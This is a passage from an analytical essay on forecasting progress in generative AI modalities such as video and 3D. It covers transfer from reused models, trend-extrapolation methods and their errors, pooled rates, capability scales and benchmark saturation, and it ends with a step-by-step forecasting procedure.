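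The second is a reused model, such as an image generator inside a video or 3D system, or a language model that writes prompts for either.

A simple formula shows why this early gain need not continue at the same rate. Suppose the reused model is worth as much as $D_0$ examples in the new modality. With $D$ examples of its own, the system's reducible loss is

$$R(D) \propto (D + D_0)^{-\beta}$$

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) count data in a similar way for language models, adding text in other languages weighted by how much it helps. The invented example below uses $\beta = 0.5$ and $D_0 = 9$ million clips. In it, a system trained from scratch on 1 million clips reaches a loss of 1.

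| Video clips used | Loss from scratch | Loss with a reused image model | Reduction from reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 10 million | 0.32 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 100 million | 0.10 | 0.096 | 4% |

Reusing the model gives a large advantage at 1 million clips. Between 1 million and 10 million clips, the loss falls by 68% for the system trained from scratch but by only 27% for the system that starts from the reused model. A forecaster who extrapolated from the initial advantage would greatly overestimate later gains.

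The size of the head start depends on the skill. When Lin and colleagues turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 into a video generator, the head start helped a lot with appearance and much less with movement. They replaced the model's encoder with one that also compresses time, which at first reduced its pictures to nonsense and raised FID from 12.8 to 294.3. FID fell to 27.8 after 200 training steps and to 13.05 after 1,600, almost as good as before. Learning video then took another 130,000 steps, with most of the computation spent on the stage in which the model learned motion.

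Training on images can weaken motion in generated video. Lin and colleagues found that adding images to the training data made clips look better but weakened their movement, so they began with video alone. In *Lynx* (2025), a system for generating videos of a particular person, one component learned no facial resemblance when trained from scratch, but did so within 10,000 steps when it started from an image model. After training on images alone, however, the system produced mostly static videos.

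Learning a skill on images first can greatly reduce the video training needed when images and video share that skill more fully. In *DreamVE* (2025), a model that had first learned to edit images needed nearly half the training steps to match the performance of one trained directly on video editing.

A developer can also renew the head start by switching to a better source model. The gain was small in *DyLoMo-DiT* (2026), which trained the same video system from different stages of an image model. After 1,000 steps of video training, the loss was 0.2425 when starting from an earlier stage and 0.2401, or 1% lower, when starting from a later one. Another 3,000 steps of video training from the earlier stage lowered the loss to 0.2139, or by 12%. The system animated a given first frame, so it needed less knowledge of appearance than it would have when working from text. Better language models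 may bring larger gains where planning is the weakness, as they did for prompts that require a calculation.

Starting from an already trained model can eventually become a handicap. Longpre and colleagues compared language models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a multilingual one. The models with the multilingual start were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) reports that small models trained first on text and then on code never caught up with models trained on code alone, even with very large amounts of code. The paper suggests that their weights had "ossified" and could no longer absorb new information well. Both studies concern text, so they don't show whether, or when, training a video model from scratch would be better than starting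 from an image model.

Evidence also suggests that a head start can bring faster learning. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026) trained networks to match recordings of brain activity with video. Each time the number of people in the training data doubled, a pretrained network improved 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as networks that started from random weights, so its lead kept growing. This is possibly because the data were scarce and the pretrained network could learn more from each recording. 3D generation might benefit in the same way, since well-built 3D examples are also scarce.

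The advantage may also depend on a model's size. *Mural* (2026) describes image generators built from language models. Starting from a language model that had already learned to interpret pictures sped up training at 3 billion parameters but helped less at 7 billion, presumably because the larger model could learn the connection between words and pictures from the training data.

The pretraining data also has to be relevant. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), pretraining helped on every dataset except the house cat genome. Data from a newer modality can also help train models in an older one. In *Fitting Image Diffusion Models on Video Datasets* (2025), Lee and Woo made training image generators more than twice as fast by using neighbouring video frames.

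### Why five successes count for less than five

Five modalities of generative AI improved within a decade largely from the same causes, so together they are weaker evidence that generative AI improves quickly than five independent cases would be. Google develops generators for images, video, speech and music, and ByteDance develops them for images, video and 3D models. Most developers use similar chips, and all five modalities have benefited from transformers and diffusion. A new chip that halves the cost of training can help all five at once.

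Statisticians can express this as an effective number of cases. If $n$ results each have the same correlation $\rho$ with every other, their average is as precise as that of

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Five modalities with a correlation of 0.5 would count as $5/3$, or about 1.7 cases. With a correlation of 0.8, they would count as 1.2. These correlations are invented, and five short histories with different measures are too little to estimate the real one.

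There is good reason to expect video and 3D models to keep improving together over the next two years, as long as both still benefit from better chips and methods. But the five successes are weak evidence that a modality without those advantages would progress as quickly. They are also weak evidence that progress would continue if computing power stopped growing, because it kept growing during all five.

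### Competition for the same chips

Sharing chips can also cause progress in different modalities to diverge. When the supply grows, every team can have more, but when it is short, giving more chips to one team leaves fewer for the others.

Training a finished video model takes a small part of a large company's computing budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, which covered language models as well as Sora. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations would take about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, or 0.3% of the budget. The top of Epoch AI's range for Sora is ten times as many operations, which would still cost under 3%. These figures leave out failed and experimental runs, which may well cost more than the final one.

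Serving users is probably a bigger source of competition. Rowand and Vickery cite an estimate by the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald that a ten-second Sora clip took about 40 minutes of chip time and cost $1.30. At that rate, sixteen clips would cost more than a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription. This cost helps explain why OpenAI chose language models over video when it closed Sora.

One company closing its video generator doesn't have to slow progress in video generation as a whole. Other companies released better video generators after Sora closed, and Rowand and Vickery point out that Kuaishou can subsidise Kling from its social-media business. Progress would slow more generally if several large developers moved their chips from video to language models at the same time, which is most likely if language models remain much more profitable.

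Modalities can also compete inside one network. The coefficients that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted imply that when half the training tokens are vision and half are audio, each audio token is worth only about two-thirds as much as in training on audio alone, on top of the loss from sharing the network's capacity. Audio had no clear effect on vision. If developers move to single networks for all kinds of output, speech and music could lose some quality unless the networks are larger or audio gets a bigger share of the training.

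## Methods for carrying a trend across, and their errors

Shared chips and methods are a good reason to expect one modality's record to help forecast another's progress, but forecasters still need a way to estimate a date or a rate, and there are at least five.

| Method | What the forecaster does | What has to be true | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Adds a fixed delay to the source's dates | The target passes the same stages at the same speed | The delay changes |
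| Rate | Extends the target's current level at the source's rate | Both improve equally fast from now on | A small error in the rate compounds |
| Partial pooling | Combines the rates of several domains with the target's own | The target is a typical member of the group | The group is small or hand-picked |
| Common scale | Places all models on one capability scale and extends the trend | One general ability explains most test scores | No test connects the target with the rest |
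| Build-up | Predicts compute, data and algorithms, then converts them into quality | The conversion holds beyond the range researchers measured | Each step adds its own error |

### Copying the timetable

To use a lag, a forecaster lists milestones that both modalities have reached, averages the delays, and adds that average to the date of a milestone that only the source modality has reached. The four pairs of milestones for images and video had delays of about 12, 22, 22 and 9 months, an average of 16. If the next delay comes from the same distribution, its one-standard-error range is about 9 to 24 months.

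The delay may also be shrinking. Image developers took 40 months to get from DALL·E 2 to editing by conversation, while video developers took 27 months to get from Sora to the same feature. A forecaster can allow for this with a straight line:

$$t_{\text{target}} = a + b\,t_{\text{source}}$$

A value of $b = 1$ means the lag is fixed, and a lower value means the target is catching up. The estimate is unreliable because $b$ is about 0.68 for these dates but was 1 between the two previous milestones.

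Averages of the delays measured so far tend to be too short, because a modality reaches its easiest milestones first. 3D generators produced recognisable objects 5 to 20 months after image generators did, but took about three years or more to produce assets usable without repair. A forecaster in 2023 would have known only the shorter delay. Forecasters can reduce this bias by including unreached milestones as minimum delays, such as "at least three years so far".

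### Copying the rate

A forecaster can instead take only the speed of improvement from the source and start from the target's own level. This worked fairly well for the computer-use forecast but would have failed badly for Tesla's self-driving.

An error in the starting level stays proportionally the same, but an error in the growth rate compounds. Suppose a target doubles three times a year. A forecaster who starts from half the true level will always be too low by a factor of two, or four months of progress. A forecaster who starts from the right level but assumes 3.6 doublings a year will be too high by a factor of 1.5 after one year, 2.3 after two and 8 after five.

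"The same rate" can also mean several things when a measure has a ceiling. Suppose image generators' success rate on a test rose from 50% to 80% in two years, and video generators now succeed 5% of the time.

| What the forecaster copies | Video after two years |
|---|---|
| The gain of 30 percentage points | 35% |
| The 60% cut in failures | 62% |
| The gain in log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$ | 17% |

All three forecasts copy the image record exactly. The forecaster has to choose a scale beforehand, preferably one on which the source's progress was close to a straight line.

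### How wrong trend forecasts usually are

A single source technology can't show how much rates vary or how often trends change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and tested trend forecasts on the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

They assumed that the logarithm of each product's cost, $y$, follows a random walk with drift:

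$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Shocks accumulate, so an unusually expensive year raises all later costs. With an ordinary trend line, we would expect the cost to return to the line.

The forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. Future shocks then add $K^2\tau$ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift also has a variance of $K^2/m$, and because the forecaster applies it for $\tau$ years, it adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. Because $K$ is itself an estimate, written $\hat K$, the error is larger than these two terms imply. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error), as a multiple of $\hat K$, is

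$$\sqrt{\tau\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{m}\right)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}}$$

where $m$ must be greater than 3. This gives:

| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the record it is based on, error in the estimated rate contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do. Most generative modalities have short records, so this applies to forecasts only a few years ahead.

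Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data up to that date. For each product and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the span of the forecast much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied.

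The researchers explained the difference by allowing a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next. Using one carry-over value for all the products, they matched the errors well at nearly every span. They chose that value to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence. The match in how errors grew over 20 spans is more convincing. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 years they could test well.

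They then forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year. Their formula gives a median 2030 price 82% below the 2013 price, with a one-standard-error range of 49% to 93% below. The chance that the price would not fall was about 5%. The range is wide even though the forecast uses 33 yearly changes, more than any generative modality has.

Farmer and Lafond pooled forecast errors across products but not rates of cost decline, so the other products informed the range around the solar forecast but not its central estimate. They also found that products with faster-falling costs had larger shocks. By their fitted line, a product whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year has a typical shock of about 0.06, compared with about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year. A forecast for a fast-moving modality probably needs a wider range too.

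### Borrowing a rate from three domains

When a modality has almost no track record, a forecaster also has to borrow the growth rate from other domains. Suppose task lengths in three domains double every 3, 4 and 20 months, which is close to METR's figures for its faster domains and for self-driving.

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Natural logarithm of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | 1.39 |
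| 4 months | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 20 months | 0.6 | −0.51 |

The average logarithm is 0.66, which gives $e^{0.66}$, or about 1.9 doublings a year. Averaging the rates directly would give 2.5 doublings a year, while averaging the doubling times would give nine months, or 1.3 doublings a year. Averaging logarithms gives 1.9 whether the calculation starts from rates or doubling times.

The standard deviation of the three logarithms is $s = 1.02$. A forecast for a new domain must allow both for the differences between domains and for the uncertainty of an average based on three:

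$$s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 1.18$$

The one-standard-error range for the new domain is therefore $e^{0.66 \pm 1.18}$, or about 0.6 to 6.3 doublings a year. Over two years, the central rate gives 15-fold growth, and the range runs from 2.3-fold to about 6,100-fold. If the new domain's time horizon is 10 minutes today, the forecast for two years from now is 2.4 hours, with a one-standard-error range from 23 minutes to 1,000 hours, which is about half a working year.

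A standard deviation estimated from only three domains is very uncertain, so a one-standard-error range should contain the new rate about 58% of the time rather than the usual 68%. A 90% range would run from 0.06 to 61 doublings a year, which is too wide to use for planning.

The calculation also treats the three domains as a random sample from a group that includes the new one, but someone chose them. Without the 20-month domain, the central rate would be 3.5 doublings a year, with a range of 2.7 to 4.4. That range can make a forecaster far too confident, because it is narrow only because the two fast domains happen to agree. The omitted domain's rate is seven standard errors below the forecast.

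Data from the target quickly become more valuable than a borrowed rate. Suppose the new domain's horizon doubles once in its first year. If measurement error gives the logarithm of that rate a standard error of 0.5, partial pooling gives the target's own record a weight of

$$w = \frac{1.18^2}{1.18^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.85$$

and gives the other domains the remaining 0.15. If the year's data are less precise, with a standard error of 1, the target's weight falls to 0.58.

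| Evidence | Doublings a year | One-standard-error range | Growth over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other domains | 1.9 | 0.6 to 6.3 | 2.3- to 6,100-fold |
| Other domains and an imprecise year | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.8 | 2.3- to 50-fold |
| Other domains and a precise year | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2.6- to 11-fold |
| The precise year alone | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 2.3- to 9.8-fold |

One good year of data from the domain being forecast removes most of the uncertainty. Data from other domains then adds very little, because their rates of progress differ so much from one another.

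### Putting every model on one scale

Pooling needs a unit that means the same in every domain, such as human working time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, constructed a unit from test scores instead. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model 0.55 units above the difficulty scores 75%, and one 0.55 units below scores 25%.

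A computer finds the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce the known scores. The forecaster then plots the most capable models by release date and extends the line. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. That was enough because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks. Forecasters can compare an old model with a new one through a chain of models between them, even if all the old model's benchmarks are now too easy.

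The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend from September 2024, but this forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

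A single scale is useful only if models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same domain and 0.68 between benchmarks in different domains. Part of this correlation arises because a model released three years later is better at nearly everything.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from time. In a three-factor analysis of twelve benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of their shared variation. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor, and adjusting for date lowered its share by 14.9 percentage points. Using several factors instead of one also predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better, although this depended on the statistical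 method. Zhu's main analysis left out the only benchmark that involved images as well as text, because too few models had a score on it. The evidence for a general ability therefore comes from text, and progress in generating pictures or sound may not track that ability.

Forecasts can use more than one scale, but the results are less stable. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities to forecast when models will overtake groups of human experts. In four of its ten runs, the program settled on a different solution, which moved the forecast dates by months or years.

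For generated media, the main obstacle is the lack of shared tests. Ho and colleagues' scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both with one reference benchmark. If video generators are tested only on video and language models only on text, each group needs its own reference, and their scores can't be compared. A model that both writes text and generates video could be tested on both and so link the two groups. But that link would be reliable only if progress in one ability usually came with progress in the other, which is what the forecaster wants to find out.

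Epoch AI scores models separately in domains such as mathematics and software, using a method like Ho and colleagues'. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this method puts every domain on the same scale as the general index. Parallel trend lines for mathematics and software therefore don't show that the two improve at the same rate.

### Building a forecast from its causes

All the methods so far extend a past trend, so they can miss a change in what drives it. A forecaster who expects such a change can instead predict the target's compute, data and algorithms separately, use a scaling law to convert those predictions into a level of error or capability, and then estimate what level people will accept.

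Ho and colleagues provide the central part of such a calculation for language models:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

$F_m$ is the number of operations used in training, $k$ is the benefit of extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. Estimates of $k$ came from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or six, each year.

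If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it contributes $0.168 \times \ln 4.5$, or 0.25 units a year, and algorithms contribute 0.30. These must add up to the observed 0.55, because $b$ is defined as whatever compute does not explain. If compute stopped growing, progress would fall to about 0.30 units a year, but someone extending the old trend would still expect 0.55.

However, the split is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave values of $k$ from 0.12 to 0.20, and the yearly reduction in compute could be anything from none to 50-fold. A forecaster of video or 3D models would need a new value of $k$, an estimate of how much suitable data remains, and a threshold for what viewers accept.

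Knowing more about causes may also improve accuracy only slightly. *Wright's law* predicts costs from the total number of units produced so far, rather than from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that forecasts from production were only slightly more accurate. Both approaches usually erred in the same direction.

### Errors that no formula removes

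Benchmarks can stop measuring progress. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks they studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference to saturation. A forecaster who extends a curve from a saturated benchmark will predict a slowdown even if the models keep improving.

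An automatic test can also drift away from human judgment. Kamath and colleagues had people check images that the prompt-following test GenEval had scored.

| Image model | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Image models improved by about 31 points on the automatic score but by about 51 in human judgment, so the score missed about two-fifths of the progress. The problem has continued. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures in the *EPIC* experiments and accepted 190 of them. If its judgments were right, the method's success rate was about 98%, not 90%.

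Some developers no longer rely on such tests. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an image generator, reports scores on GenEval and a similar test, DPG-Bench, only for reference because the scores differ too much from people's preferences. GPT-Image-2 scores 86.0 on DPG-Bench and the older open model Qwen-Image scores 88.3, although blind voters rate GPT-Image-2 well above every open model.

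A change in measurement can also look like a change in progress. Ho and colleagues found that capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's time horizons also began growing faster at about that time, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both accelerations could reflect a common fault in measurement, because researchers design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with steady progress.

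Choosing milestones after the fact can produce a pattern by chance. The two diffusion papers were 22 months apart, as were the announcements of DALL·E 2 and Sora, but this match could be a coincidence rather than a sign of a fixed lag. If each milestone's lag were a random whole number of months from 8 to 24, the chance of at least two lags matching exactly would be 32% with four milestones and 96% with ten.

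People also tend to study domains that improved quickly. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 products because the costs had not clearly fallen, and one of these was nuclear power, whose costs had risen. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new technology will improve. Image generation became the usual source for forecasts because it improved so much, so a forecaster who starts from it is starting from an unusually successful case.

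The hardest changes to predict come from outside the target's own record. In early 2022, a trend fitted to 3D generators could not have shown that researchers would soon use an image model as a critic. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts include several abrupt changes of trend, so their measured errors allow for typical changes of this kind, but a young modality's record may contain none. A forecaster can add a chance that a new method appears. If that chance is 15% a year, the chance of at least one new method within three years is $1 - 0.85^3$, or 39%. The 15% would be a judgment, but omitting it amounts to assuming that the chance is zero. A forecaster can treat setbacks, such as a court ruling or the loss of a major developer, in the same way.

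### A procedure for forecasters

Language models can do the arithmetic, but their forecasts need checking. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances published after their training data ended. On average, every model dated the advances too late, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. The test's date range partly causes this bias. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and the last advances dated from March 2026, so its answers could be years too late but only months too early. The results on yes-or-no questions are more worrying, because all six models did about as well as chance and worse than always answering no.

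The steps below use the example of a public tool that makes a one-minute video in a single generation.

1. **Define the milestone.** Choose the deadline, the minimum quality and the judge before looking up any dates from the source modality.
2. **Extend the target's own record.** The longest single clip from a public tool grew from about 20 to 30 seconds in 20 months, which would put one minute in mid-2029. ByteDance's clips doubled from 15 to 30 seconds in six months, which would put it in early 2027.
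3. **Check what the source can contribute.** The image record may help with the minimum quality, but not with clip length. Also name the target's scarcest input, here probably compute, and check whether it limited the source too.
4. **Choose a method that suits the data.** Use a pooled rate when the target has almost no history, and give its own record more weight as it grows. Use a common scale only if enough models have taken both kinds of test. Build up from causes if compute or data are about to change.
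5. **Hindcast.** Hide the last two years and forecast them twice, once from the target's own record and once with the borrowed trend. Keep the borrowed trend only if it reduces the error.
6. **Widen the range.** Allow for measurement error, the small number of domains and the chance of a new method. Then state a probability for the deadline as well as a central date.
7. **Decide what would change the forecast.** Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment. For one-minute clips, these could be a 45-second clip from any public tool, or another large developer leaving video. After the deadline, publish the score, because the field still has few resolved forecasts to learn from.
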